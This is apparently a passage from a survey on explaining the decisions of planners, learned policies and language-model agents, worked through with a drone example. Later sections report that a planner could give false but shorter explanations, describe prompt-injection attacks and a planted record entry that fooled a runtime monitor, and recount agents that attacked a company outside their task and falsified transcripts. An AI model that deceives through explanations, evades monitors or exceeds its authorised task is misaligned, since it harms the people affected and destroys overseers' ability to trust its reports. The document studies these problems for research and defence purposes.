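The school comes up only if the operator asks why the drone did not photograph both B and C. The best flight that photographs both crosses the school, for a total of 5 rather than 3. With the lower penalty, the operator would instead ask why the drone crossed the school. The program would forbid the crossing and find that the drone then misses C, for a total of 3 rather than 2. This answer is correct given the numbers, but the operator, who had said "never", would hardly accept it.

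### Who sets the numbers

Explanations of this kind can show that an action follows from the weights but not that the weights are right, so the choice of weights needs its own justification. Merhout and Inclezan chose the hospital's penalties themselves and give their reasons. They penalise understaffing more heavily because it threatens the hospital's operations, and they give the nurses' wishes 3 points rather than 1 or 2 out of respect for the nurses' needs. These reasons are sensible, but the program doesn't include them in its answers.

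The numbers also have consequences that their authors may not have intended. A shift that is one nurse short costs 5 + 1 = 6 points, while three broken preferences cost 9. If the solver simply adds up the penalties, it will leave a shift one nurse short to satisfy three preferences, even though Merhout and Inclezan meant staffing to matter more. (A separate constraint prevents it from leaving a shift with nobody at all.)

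The drone's penalties have the same weakness. Suppose the penalty for crossing the school is 5, and the operator asks for two photographs at each site instead of one. The penalty for leaving out B or C is now 6, so the drone crosses the school. Nobody changed the rule about the school or its penalty, and the children are at no less risk. Enough photographs will outweigh any finite penalty, so an operator who wants the drone never to cross the school can't express that with a number alone.

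Priorities solve this problem. If the ban ranks above the photographs, the drone skips a site no matter how many photographs it has to take there. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz acknowledge that a large enough weight would have the same effect, but they keep priorities because priorities are easier to specify and distinguish rules that people are willing to trade off from rules that they aren't, such as moral norms. It may also be impossible to choose a large enough weight in advance, since people may not know how many objects the agent will encounter.

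Ranking has a drawback too. A drone that ranks the ban first would give up every photograph rather than cross an empty school on a Sunday. The operator might prefer a trade-off or an exception to the rule. It seems best to rank the few rules that must always take priority and use weights among the rest, which the system of Kasenberg and colleagues allows. An explanation based on ranks is also easier to dispute than one based on weights. The operator can say whether the school should come before the photographs, but would find it harder to say whether its weight should be 5 or 4.

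### Checking a plan against an ethical principle

In moral philosophy, people disagree about more than the weights. Some hold that certain acts are wrong whatever their results, others that only the results count. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, turn several such principles into tests for a plan. The person who writes the model gives each action and each fact a number, which is negative if it is morally bad. A plan's result is worth the sum of the numbers of all the facts in its final state. The principles include:

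- **Deontological:** no action in the plan is bad in itself.
- **Utilitarian:** no reachable state is worth more than the plan's final state.
- **Do no harm:** the final state contains no bad fact that the agent could have avoided by leaving out some of the plan's actions.
- **Do no instrumental harm:** no bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal.

Lindner and colleagues apply the tests to the footbridge version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. In their model, the five people's survival is worth 5 and their deaths −5, the man's survival is worth 1 and his death −1, and the act of pushing is worth −1. The final state is worth 5 − 1 = 4 with the push and 1 − 5 = −4 without it. The utilitarian principle therefore permits the push and forbids doing nothing, while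 the deontological principle forbids the push because the act itself is bad.

In another version, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one man. Pulling a lever is not bad in itself, so the deontological principle permits it, but "do no harm" forbids it, because the man would live if the bystander left the lever alone. "Do no instrumental harm" permits it because the man's death is only a side effect. The program tests this by deleting his death from the effects and checking whether the five still survive, which they do. In the footbridge version they would not, because the man's body stops the trolley.

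The principle of double effect permits a plan only if its actions are not bad in themselves, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to the goal, and the final state has a value above zero. Pulling the lever meets all four conditions. Pushing the man violates two of them, because pushing is bad in itself and his death is a means to the goal. A program can report these two violations as its reasons for rejecting the push.

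For the drone, the utilitarian test depends on what the final state records. Suppose each photograph is worth 3 and being home is worth 10. (If being home had no value, the best state would be a drone stranded at C after the lawful detour.) The 10-unit loop across the school then ends in a state worth 19, the highest possible value, because that state doesn't record the crossing. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to carry such facts forward. If the model records the crossing and values it at −5, the loop is worth 14, less than the 16 for photographing only A and B lawfully. At −2, the loop is worth 17, and the test permits it. The deontological test forbids the loop if the modeller gives the crossing any negative value.

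The tests also differ in difficulty. For the deontological principle, a program only has to go through the plan once. For "do no harm", it may have to consider leaving out every combination of actions, and a plan with 20 actions has over a million combinations. The utilitarian test is as hard as planning in the worst case, because the program must compare the plan's result with everything else the agent could have brought about. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) covers only deontology, utilitarianism and "do no harm".

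*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) combines these tests with contrastive questions. In its example, a robot caring for an elderly man called Frank is trying to get him to exercise. It can beg him, or lie that its owners will scrap it if he does not stay healthy. If the plan uses the lie, a moderator can ask for one that uses begging instead. The program then explains that the original plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, and that the alternative is permissible because begging is not bad.

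The explanation shows where the plans differ, but its moral content is the label "bad" that the modeller gave to lying. A moderator who thinks a kind lie is acceptable would learn only that the modeller disagreed. Krarup and colleagues had not yet tested with users whether such comparisons help.

### Arguing for a plan step by step

A user who doubts a plan may want to challenge it piece by piece. *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) provides argument schemes for this purpose. An argument scheme is a standard pattern of premises and a conclusion, and its critical questions are the standard ways to challenge it. The paper has one scheme each for an action, a state, a goal and the whole plan.

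The user starts by asking whether the plan can be a solution. The planner answers by going through the states from start to goal. The user can then ask whether a particular action, state or goal is possible, and the planner answers with the matching scheme. If the drone's operator asks whether it can fly from B to C across the school, the planner replies that it can, because the action requires the drone to be at B with at least 3 units of battery, and it is at B with 7. The user cannot repeat a question about the same part of the plan, so the conversation always ends.

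Formally, each question attacks an argument, and the planner's answer attacks the question. Mahesar and Parsons show that the argument for the whole plan survives every attack exactly when the plan is valid. The dialogue therefore establishes whether the plan is valid, as a validator such as VAL does, but the user can choose which steps to examine. If the user stops early, the system records the explanation as acceptable, although the user may have just lost patience.

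All four critical questions are about what is possible, not what is permitted, so the loop across the school would survive every challenge. Adding a question such as "does this action break a rule?" would require a scheme that refers to the rules. The guarantee also holds only if the user accepts every surviving argument and believes only the facts in the planner's model. An operator who knows that builders have closed the route between A and B would rightly reject the plan, however well the planner answered.

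## When the person and the agent have different models

If an operator rejects a drone's route because builders have closed it, the operator disagrees with the drone's model, and comparing plans within that model won't resolve the disagreement. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) use the word "soliloquy" for a planner's explanation of its decisions only in terms of its own model. They propose model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting the parts of the person's model that make the plan look wrong.

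### Correcting the person's model

The method uses two models of the same planning problem. M_agent is the agent's own, and M_person is the problem as the person understands it. Let c(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan does not work there, and let c\*(M) be the lowest cost of any plan in M. The agent's plan π is optimal in M_agent but not in M_person, so the person expects something else. An explanation is a set of corrections E, each of which brings one detail of M_person into line with M_agent. It is complete if

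c(π, M_person + E) = c\*(M_person + E)

In other words, once the person has accepted the corrections, they can find no better plan.

Suppose the drone must obey the ban on crossing the school. Its first priority is to take as many photographs as it can, and its second is to save battery. With 11 units of battery, it photographs A and B and returns the way it came, using 8 units. This surprises the operator, who believes that the way round the school takes 3 units rather than 5. In the operator's model, a loop that obeys the ban takes 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10 units and lets the drone photograph all three sites. If the drone corrects the operator's 3 to 5, the loop takes 12 units, which is more than the drone has, and the operator can see why it skipped C.

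Contrastive explanation ignores the person's model. If the operator asked for a lawful plan with all three photographs, the method of Krarup and colleagues would find none. That answer would be correct, but an operator who had just added up 10 units would suspect a fault in the planner.

The two approaches can be combined. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, a survey by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati of their own work, distinguishes "why not this other plan?" from "why this plan?" To answer the first question, the corrections only have to make the agent's plan better than the one the person named. The second question covers every possible alternative, so the agent's plan has to be optimal in the corrected model.

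An agent can also avoid surprising people by doing what they expect. The survey describes a robot in a collapsed building whose commander has an outdated map. The robot can clear some rubble and follow roughly the expected route, which requires one correction to the map, or take its own best route and explain three. It chooses the plan and the corrections that minimise

number of corrections + α × (extra cost of the plan in M_agent)

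A low α favours the expected route, and a high α favours the efficient one. The drone does not have this choice, because the flight its operator expects would strand it at C.

### How much to correct

Suppose the operator has a second mistaken belief, that a photograph fills 1% of the drone's image memory when it really fills 5%. Three photographs fit either way. Chakraborti and colleagues compare four kinds of explanation, which would give the operator the following corrections:

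| Kind | What it corrects | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | every difference between the models | detour and memory |
| Plan patch | every difference in the actions that the plan uses | memory only |
| Minimally complete | the smallest set that makes the plan optimal | detour only |
| Minimally monotonic | the smallest set that keeps the plan optimal whatever else the person learns | detour only |

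The plan patch is easy to compute but fails here because it covers only the actions in the drone's plan. The operator learns about the memory, because the drone takes photographs, but not about the one figure that matters, because the drone never flies the detour. The model patch always includes the reason, but may list it among dozens of irrelevant differences.

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the person's model and tries single corrections, then pairs and so on, until the agent's plan is optimal in the corrected model. Each attempt requires finding the best plan in that model, so the program saves time by first trying corrections to actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the person currently expects. The operator expects the loop round the school, so the program would soon try the detour.

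In the tests, Chakraborti and colleagues produced the person's model by randomly deleting conditions and effects from the agent's. For four problems about planetary rovers, the smallest explanation corrected only one or two of the ten differences between the models. For four delivery problems, it corrected at least four of the five. The search takes much longer as the models diverge. On one problem about stacking blocks, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the search for the best plan with simpler checks, but for two of the delivery problems it returned three corrections when five were necessary.

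### When a later correction undoes the explanation

A minimally complete explanation doesn't correct the person's other mistakes, and it may work only because of them. The 2017 paper illustrates this with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the plan. If they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because they still don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso and think the robot has left out a separate crouch.

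The same can happen with the drone's battery. Suppose the operator has three wrong figures: 3 instead of 5 for the detour, 1 instead of 2 for the leg between A and B, and 4 instead of 3 for the leg between C and H.

| What the operator has corrected | Lawful loop | Within 11 units? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 10 | yes |
| detour | 2 + 1 + 5 + 4 = 12 | no |
| detour and C–H | 2 + 1 + 5 + 3 = 11 | yes |
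| detour and A–B | 2 + 2 + 5 + 4 = 13 | no |
| all three | 2 + 2 + 5 + 3 = 12 | no |

Correcting the operator's figure for the detour is enough for now. But if they then learn the true figure for the last leg, they will again expect three photographs, even though everything they have been told is true. The minimally monotonic explanation corrects the figures for both the detour and the leg from A to B, so learning the true figure for the last leg no longer changes what the operator expects.

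To find such an explanation, the program works in the opposite direction, starting from the agent's model and putting the person's mistakes back. It looks for the largest set in which no mistake or combination of mistakes makes the plan look wrong. The explanation then corrects the remaining mistakes. If one set of mistakes makes the plan look wrong, the program can skip every larger set that contains it. On the rover problems, this search still took between half an hour and just over an hour, compared with less than two minutes for a minimally complete explanation, and the explanations it found were not any longer. For a single flight, the shorter search is usually enough. An operator who works with the drone every day will keep learning about it, so the longer search seems worth the extra time.

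### When the person's beliefs are uncertain

So far the agent has had an exact copy of the person's model. If it is unsure about k details of that model, the person might have any of 2ᵏ models. Chakraborti and colleagues define the robustness of an explanation as the total probability of the models in which it works. If the drone's software assigns a 70% chance that the operator believes the wrong figure for the detour and a 30% chance that they know the right one, saying nothing has a robustness of 0.3 and correcting the figure has a robustness of 1.

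An explanation with a robustness of 1 works whatever the person believes, but it may repeat what they already know. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that this can annoy people and reduce their trust. The agent can first ask a question, such as "do you know that the detour takes 5 units?", and explain only if the answer shows that the person needs it. The same method can produce one explanation for several people with different misconceptions, by treating each person's model as one of the possibilities.

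Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, represent the person's beliefs as logical statements with weights. The probability of a possible state of the world is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the statements that are true in it. An explanation has two parts: ε⁺, which the person should accept, and ε⁻, which they should give up. If φ is the claim to be explained, the explanation's gain is

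G = log₂ [P(φ | ε⁺) / P(φ)] + log₂ [P(ε⁺ | not ε⁻) / P(ε⁺)]

The left-hand term measures how much accepting ε⁺ would raise the probability of φ, and the right-hand term measures how much giving up ε⁻ would raise the probability of ε⁺. Another score, explanatory power, adds a bonus for the probabilities of ε⁺ and ε⁻ themselves.

For the drone, φ is "it was right to leave out C". Suppose the operator can do the arithmetic and thinks the detour costs either 3 or 5, with a weight of 2 on the belief that it costs 3. The probability of 3 is then e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, so the probability of φ is 0.12. Accepting the figure of 5 raises this to 1, and each term of the gain is log₂(1 / 0.12), for a total of about 6.1. With a weight of 1, the operator would be 73% sure of the wrong figure and the gain would be 3.8. The gain measures how much would change if the person accepted the explanation,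 so it is higher the more firmly they hold the mistaken belief. It doesn't account for how likely they are to accept the explanation, and a person who holds the belief firmly may be the hardest to convince.

Vasileiou and colleagues also want the weights to represent two kinds of uncertainty, which a single probability cannot do. People hold beliefs with varying confidence, and the agent is unsure what those beliefs are. For example, an operator may be certain that the detour costs 3, while the drone's software assigns only a 70% chance to the operator believing this.

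In tests with a limit of 500 seconds per problem, the program explained 28 of 37 planning problems when the two models differed least and 24 when they differed most. The weights were random, and Vasileiou and colleagues leave open how an agent would learn real ones.

### Unsolvable problems in hybrid systems

Reconciliation can also explain why a task is impossible when the person thinks they know how to do it. Sarwar develops a version for hybrid systems, where the person's model allows at least one plan and the agent's allows none up to a chosen length. In the thesis's example, a warehouse robot with 10 units of charge has to carry a box across a grid. It uses 2 units in an ordinary cell and 4 in a cell with spilled oil. The person does not know about the oil or some of the obstacles.

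The program takes the routes in the person's model one at a time:

1. It ignores the battery and follows the route through the agent's map. If a connection is missing, such as the way into a blocked cell, the program reports it and removes it from the person's map.
2. If the route exists, the program checks it against the battery use that the person assumes. A route that fails even there needs no explanation, because the person has no reason to expect it.
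3. If the route passes that test, the program checks it against the true battery use. It has to fail, since the agent's model contains no plan, and the program looks for the cause.

In the last step, the program writes the route as a set of linear constraints on times, positions and charge. It then extracts an irreducible infeasible set, which is a group of constraints that can't all be met, but could be if any one were removed. In the warehouse, the conflict comes from the oily cells, where the robot loses too much charge to reach the charging station.

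Such a set does not always single out the person's mistake. For the drone's lawful loop, it would contain the battery use of all four legs, because dropping any of them would bring the total below 11. But the operator was wrong about only one leg, the detour, which a comparison with M_person would identify.

The order of the steps saves time because checking a map is much faster than solving constraints. In the warehouse, 44% of the routes needed no explanation, and in a second example, about monitoring a water level, 72% needed none. Explaining one route took 0.2 seconds on average, but going through all the routes took about 23 minutes. Because the program corrects the person one route at a time, it may make more corrections than necessary.

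### Can the agent know what the person believes?

The 2017 method assumes that the agent has the person's model, written in the same planning language as its own, but people's beliefs don't come in that form. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that help people with everyday tasks, because it would be cumbersome for people to supply their whole mental model. The paper proposes a procedure that doesn't need an explicit model of the person and can also explain disagreements about the starting state.

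*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) drops the person's model altogether. When one party takes over a task from another, a model of what the recipient believes would be an "unverifiable estimate", so the system reconciles reports about the state of the task and records the source of each piece of information. This suits a handover, where people mostly need to know the state of the task. It would not help the drone's operator, who may know exactly where the drone is and still have the wrong figure for the detour.

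The operator's surprise does give some evidence of what they believe. If they expect three lawful photographs on 11 units and are right about how much the other legs use, they must think that the detour uses at most 4. But they might instead know the correct figure for the detour and think that the battery holds 14 units. Telling them that the detour uses 5 would then explain nothing. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that if an explanation fails, the agent should conclude that its estimate of the person's model was wrong and ask for more information. Using the estimate to start a conversation is much safer than relying on it for a single, final explanation.

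### Do people look for the best plan?

Completeness also requires the person to judge plans by whether they are optimal, and to be as good as the planner at finding the best one. The operator only has to add up four numbers, but with hundreds of actions, someone could accept every correction and still not see that the plan is the best one. The smallest explanation would not be enough for them. Others may be content with any plan that works and need no correction. The survey acknowledges that its authors had not modelled people's computing ability, and suggests testing whether the plan is among the best few rather than the single best. A person who cannot work out the consequences of a correction probably also needs a comparison of plans, such as "the detour costs 5, so the loop you had in mind would take 12".

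### Whose model is right?

All the corrections move the person's model towards the agent's. Vasileiou and colleagues defend this by saying that the agent explains from its own perspective and assumes its model is correct. That explains why the agent would offer the explanation, but it doesn't give the person a reason to believe it. If a new path has cut the detour to 3 units and nobody has updated the drone's model, the operator was right. The drone's explanation would lead them to accept the wrong figure and give up a photograph the drone could have taken.

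Chakraborti and colleagues recognise that the agent's model may be wrong and that people may correct it in conversation. The method can still help then, because it shows the operator which figure is in dispute, and someone can measure the detour. This works for disagreements about facts, but a planning model also contains the goal. If the drone's goal differs from the operator's, the same search could "correct" the operator about what they want. The operator sets the task, so the drone's goal should be corrected instead.

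### Explanations that deceive

The search looks for changes to the person's beliefs that make a plan appear optimal. Each change must also agree with the agent's model. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that without this requirement, a planner could generate explanations that are false according to its own model.

A false explanation can even need fewer corrections than an honest one. For the operator with three wrong figures, an honest explanation that lasts takes two corrections. The single false statement that the detour takes 6 units would last just as well, because the loop would then need at least 2 + 1 + 6 + 3 = 12 units, whatever the operator later learned about the other legs. A program that minimised only the number of corrections would therefore choose the false statement.

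Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on this line of research, acknowledge that an agent can also use the mental models behind helpful explanations to lie or hide its goals. They add that people may not realise that an apparently simple tool is modelling them, and so may not be on their guard. Designers also cannot count on users to object to every lie. In one study described in the earlier survey, participants were generally positive about lying for the greater good, especially if the teammate would not find out.

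An agent that makes only true corrections can still mislead people by what it leaves out. The survey notes that asking questions in order to explain less could count as lying by omission. Minimal explanations leave false beliefs in place by design. For example, the operator may still think that a photograph fills 1% of the memory. This is harmless on a flight with three photographs, but on a flight with thirty the memory would run out. The operator should therefore be able to ask for the full list of differences and check each figure against a source other than the drone.

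## Learned policies and language-model agents

The operator can check a planner's figures because someone wrote them down in a model, but many agents have no such model. A drone trained by reinforcement learning tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward after each one. Over many flights it learns a policy that tends to earn high rewards. The policy may be a neural network that takes in the drone's position, battery level and photographs and outputs the next action. The network has no entry for the cost of the detour, so the operator can't look it up or correct it.

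### Checking and comparing without a model

A program can still check a learned policy's trajectory against a rule, because it needs only the record and the rule. It can also explain the verdict. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) defines two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of observations that guarantees the verdict whatever the rest of the record contains. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of observations whose change could reverse the verdict. Suppose a longer flight crosses the school at steps 3 and 6. Either crossing alone is an abductive explanation, because it is enough to break the rule. The only contrastive explanation contains both crossings, because changing just one would leave the rule broken.

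But changing an entry in the flight record, such as replacing "over the school at step 3" with "not over the school", doesn't show whether the drone could have reached C another way. That depends on distances and battery use, which the record may not contain. Answering "why not go round?" therefore requires a simulator or a model built for the purpose.

With a simulator, the operator can place the drone at B with 7 units of battery, force it to take the detour and let the policy continue. The drone arrives at C with 2 units and cannot get home. This answer is useful, but it partly depends on how the policy flies after the forced action. With a 12-unit battery, the drone would reach C with 3 units, exactly enough to return. A policy that never met this situation in training might waste those units by turning back towards B, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the detour was impossible.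 The test shows only how the policy would continue, not the best way to continue, which a planner looks for. A program could search the simulator for it, but would then be using the simulator as a planning model.

Another option is to train a simpler policy that imitates the original. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers, lists 34 works that build such surrogates, half of which use decision trees, and 54 that learn a readable policy from the start. A surrogate explains the original only where the two agree. A decision tree that chooses the same action as the original in 99 of 100 situations may still differ in the one that needs explaining, such as the flight over the school.

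### Inferring rules from behaviour

Brindise and Langbort assumed the rules were known in advance when they worked out each rule's status. If nobody has written any rules down, a program can look for them in the agent's behaviour. *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (Kim, Muise and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that searches for LTL formulas that hold in one set of trajectories but fail in another, such as a drone's flights before and after retraining. The method needs no model of the environment, so it can compare learned policies as well as planners.

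The formulas follow seven templates, such as "always p", "eventually p", "p until q" and "whenever p occurs, q follows later". A formula can join several statements with "and" if they all use the same template. With 20 plain labels, a template that relates two of them allows 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to test one by one.

Kim and colleagues therefore use Bayes' theorem. If X stands for the two sets of trajectories, the probability of a formula φ given X is proportional to

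P(φ) × P(X | φ)

The prior, P(φ), is the formula's probability before the program looks at the trajectories. It is the product of three terms:

P(φ) = P(template) × P(number of statements) × P(labels)

The user can give some templates and labels more weight than others. The term for labels is the average weight of the labels in the formula. The term for the number of statements falls with each added statement, which favours short formulas.

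The likelihood, P(X | φ), measures how well the formula separates the sets. Each trajectory in A contributes a factor of 1 − α if it satisfies φ and α otherwise. Each trajectory in B contributes 1 − β if it violates φ and β otherwise. Kim and colleagues set α and β to 0.01. Misclassifying one trajectory therefore divides a formula's likelihood by 99 but does not rule the formula out, which allows for errors in the records.

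The program searches for probable formulas in 2,000 steps. At each step it usually proposes adding or removing one statement, but sometimes it draws a new formula from the prior. It tends to accept proposals that are more probable than the current formula.

Kim and colleagues tested the program on 18 problems from six planning domains, with 20 randomly generated rules for each problem. For each rule, a planner produced 20 trajectories that obeyed it and 20 that broke it. The average accuracy of the inferred formulas ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across the problems, and the formulas almost always included the rule used to produce the trajectories. The program took less than five seconds. An earlier exact method, which searches for a single shortest formula, often failed to finish within five minutes.

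The program also worked when some trajectories were mislabelled. When Kim and colleagues swapped a quarter of the trajectories between the sets, the inferred formulas still had an average accuracy above 0.9 on the original sets. Performance fell sharply once they swapped more than 40%.

These accuracy figures measure how well the formulas fit the trajectories the program inferred them from, not how well they predict new behaviour. The tests also favoured the program, because every hidden rule followed one of its templates. In a simulated air-combat exercise, an expert had sorted 24 missions into two sets, and the program found ten formulas with an accuracy of 0.96. It could not find the perfect rule, which combined several templates. Under one of the ten formulas, friendly losses must always stay below 25% and nobody may ever shoot at the striker aircraft. The expert found the formulas consistent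 with the mission's aim, but a plausible explanation can still leave out part of the rule.

### Two flights and three rules

In the tests on planning problems, the researchers knew which rule had shaped the behaviour, but the program still returned an average of 3 to 115 formulas, depending on the problem.

Suppose set A contains the flight H–A–B–A–H, which uses 8 of the drone's 11 units of battery. Set B contains the loop across the school, which uses 10. At least three rules separate them:

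| Rule | Flight to A and B | Loop across the school |
|---|---|---|
| never fly over the school | kept | broken |
| never go to C | kept | broken |
| always have at least 3 units left | kept | broken |

All three rules use the "always" template with a single statement. If the user gives every label the same weight, the rules have the same prior and the same likelihood, 0.99 × 0.99. The operator could move the "school" rule to the top of the list by giving that label more weight, but the ranking would then reflect what the operator cares about, not new evidence about the drone.

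More flights can help narrow down the possible rules. If the drone later photographs A, returns to H and then photographs C, it uses 10 units without crossing the school. It has then visited C and finished with 1 unit left, so only the rule about the school still fits.

Without such a flight, the operator may never notice the difference between avoiding the school and keeping a reserve. Every flight that crosses the school and returns home uses at least 10 units, so a drone that always keeps 3 of its 11 units in reserve will never cross. If the operator fits a 14-unit battery, the same drone can cross the school and land with 4 units. Every earlier flight would have fitted the rule "Never fly over the school", so the operator would have relied on it even though the drone never had that rule.

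An inferred rule summarises what the agent did in the recorded situations, so neither rule has to be the agent's reason. The agent may have turned back at B because strong winds near C lowered its rewards during training. To find out whether the school affects the policy's decisions, someone has to change one thing at a time, for example by moving the school in the simulator while keeping the distances and the battery the same.

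The inference method also affects which rule ranks highest. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) infers rules from a teacher's demonstrations, and gives a more restrictive rule a higher likelihood than a looser one when the demonstrations satisfy both. Given only the flight to A and B, this likelihood would favour "never cross the school and never go to C" over either ban alone, whereas Kim and colleagues' prior would favour a single ban. Preferring the stricter rule makes sense when a teacher chose the flight to illustrate the rules, but less sense when nobody chose the drone's flights for that purpose.

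If a policy gets a drone home on 95% of windy days, the rule "eventually, always at H" does not hold on every flight, but calling it simply false would hide how reliable the drone is. Roy, Pote and colleagues infer rules with probabilities, such as "the drone gets home with a probability of at least 0.9". Their method starts from Markov chains, which specify the probability of each next state, so applying it to a drone requires estimating those probabilities first.

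### Written rules for language-model agents

In a language-model agent, the language model chooses the actions itself, though language models can also serve as interfaces to planners. The agent receives a request in ordinary language and calls tools, such as programs that read email, transfer money or delete files. Its trajectory is the sequence of messages, tool calls and results.

According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what language-model agents may do. One of the survey's examples, G(¬auth → ¬access), forbids access to data while the agent is not authenticated. Another, G(tool_call → X verify_output), requires the agent to verify a tool's output at the step after the call.

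Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how well such rules detect harmful behaviour in existing records. They wrote five rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of risky action: destroying data, removing a protection, committing money, sending information out, or changing a device or its settings. With O p ("once p") meaning that p is true now or was true earlier, the rule about destruction is

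G(destructive(a) → O approved(a)), for every action a

The program classifies each tool call by the kind of action it performs, using keywords such as "delete" or "transfer". Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tool names themselves, and the program's classifications matched theirs for 47. They then ran the rules on three collections of records. AgentDojo contains attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, STAC contains attacks spread over several harmless-looking steps, and R-Judge contains safe and unsafe behaviour in various settings.

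| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmful runs missed | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 70.1% of 1,931 | 29.9% | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | 28.2% | no harmless runs included |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 76.4% | 16.3% of 270 |

The AgentDojo figures in the table are for an older language model, GPT-4o. Across 22 sets of runs by different models, the rules flagged 48% to 92% of successful attacks and 17% to 35% of harmless runs. The detection rate on R-Judge is low because most of its unsafe cases involve the meaning of a text, such as bad advice, which a rule about approvals does not cover.

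These rules would raise too many false alarms to be suitable for blocking actions automatically. If 10 of 1,000 runs contained a successful attack and the AgentDojo rates applied, the program would flag about 7 of those runs and 290 harmless ones. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable only for selecting runs for a person to review.

Most of these alarms are correct under the formula because the agent, like a drone that crosses the school on a Sunday, did act without a recorded approval. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs records an approval, because the user sends a single message at the start and cannot approve anything later. The rule therefore flags every risky action, and a list of keywords would have produced the same result. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a collection of customer-service conversations, the user explicitly gave permission before the agent changed anything.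 Rules about approval could be more useful there, but τ-bench does not label attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not measure how well the rules detect them.

A rule that refers to earlier events in the record can do better. For bank transfers, they replaced the requirement for approval with one that the payee must already appear in the account data:

G(transfer(p) → O known_payee(p)), for every payee p

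False alarms fell from 11 to 6 in only 25 harmless banking runs, or from 44% to 24%. Detection also fell, from 79% to 70%. Across all models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs.

The improvement depends on a record that an attacker can partly write. When Kekatos and colleagues planted a fake account entry that named the attacker as a payee, the program accepted 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. They then counted a payee as known only if the name came from a lookup the agent itself had made. This defeated all the planted entries without changing the detection or false-alarm rates. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still deceive the program.

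All these tests used finished records, so they do not show how an agent would behave if a program blocked its actions. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports much better results from simulated missions, such as evacuating casualties. Its method splits each written policy into conditions on place, time and the meaning of text, and checks each separately. With all three checks and a cautious blocking policy, no attacks succeeded and the researchers observed no false alarms. With only one or two of the checks, a substantial share of attacks succeeded. These results are little guide to the false-alarm rate in everyday office work, where sending an email may be part of an attack or part of the agent's task.

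Checking the meaning of text also requires a program that turns the text into true-or-false labels. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which labels the messages in a conversation this way and then checks rules about what happened earlier. If the program mislabels a refusal as consent, the verdict will be wrong even if the logic is applied correctly.

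Investigators faced similar problems in 2026 when they compared agents' records with what the agents were authorised to do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a security test, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The records showed that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated, that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that agents had recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. The records did not show whether the agents had taken requests from other agents as instructions, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it considered often unreliable, to analyse the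 rest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes agents acting against real people and organisations during a different test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports a total of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. But the legal news service Out-Law reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. It was therefore easier to establish from the record what the agents did than which instruction they had broken.

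### One problem or several?

Planners, learned policies and language-model agents all make series of decisions in which earlier choices affect later ones. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics, who now mostly work separately, should treat explaining such decisions as one general problem. The paper does not discuss language-model agents, but they fit its definition of an agent that makes related decisions over time in pursuit of a goal.

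One argument for this is that explanations of all these agents need to relate a decision to the agent's task and its later actions, which methods designed for single decisions don't do. Such a method might show that the drone's policy turned back at B mainly because of the battery reading, but it would not show how turning back helps the drone complete its task or what the policy would do next.

Baier and colleagues also argue that the separate fields could learn from each other. Reinforcement learning researchers have developed ways to summarise a whole policy, and these would also help people understand a plan with hundreds of actions. Model reconciliation could help someone who misunderstands the task of a robot with a learned policy, but researchers have hardly tried it for this. According to the paper, every existing method could in principle work in the other fields, and each field's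 choice of problems reflects the information available and what practitioners find most pressing.

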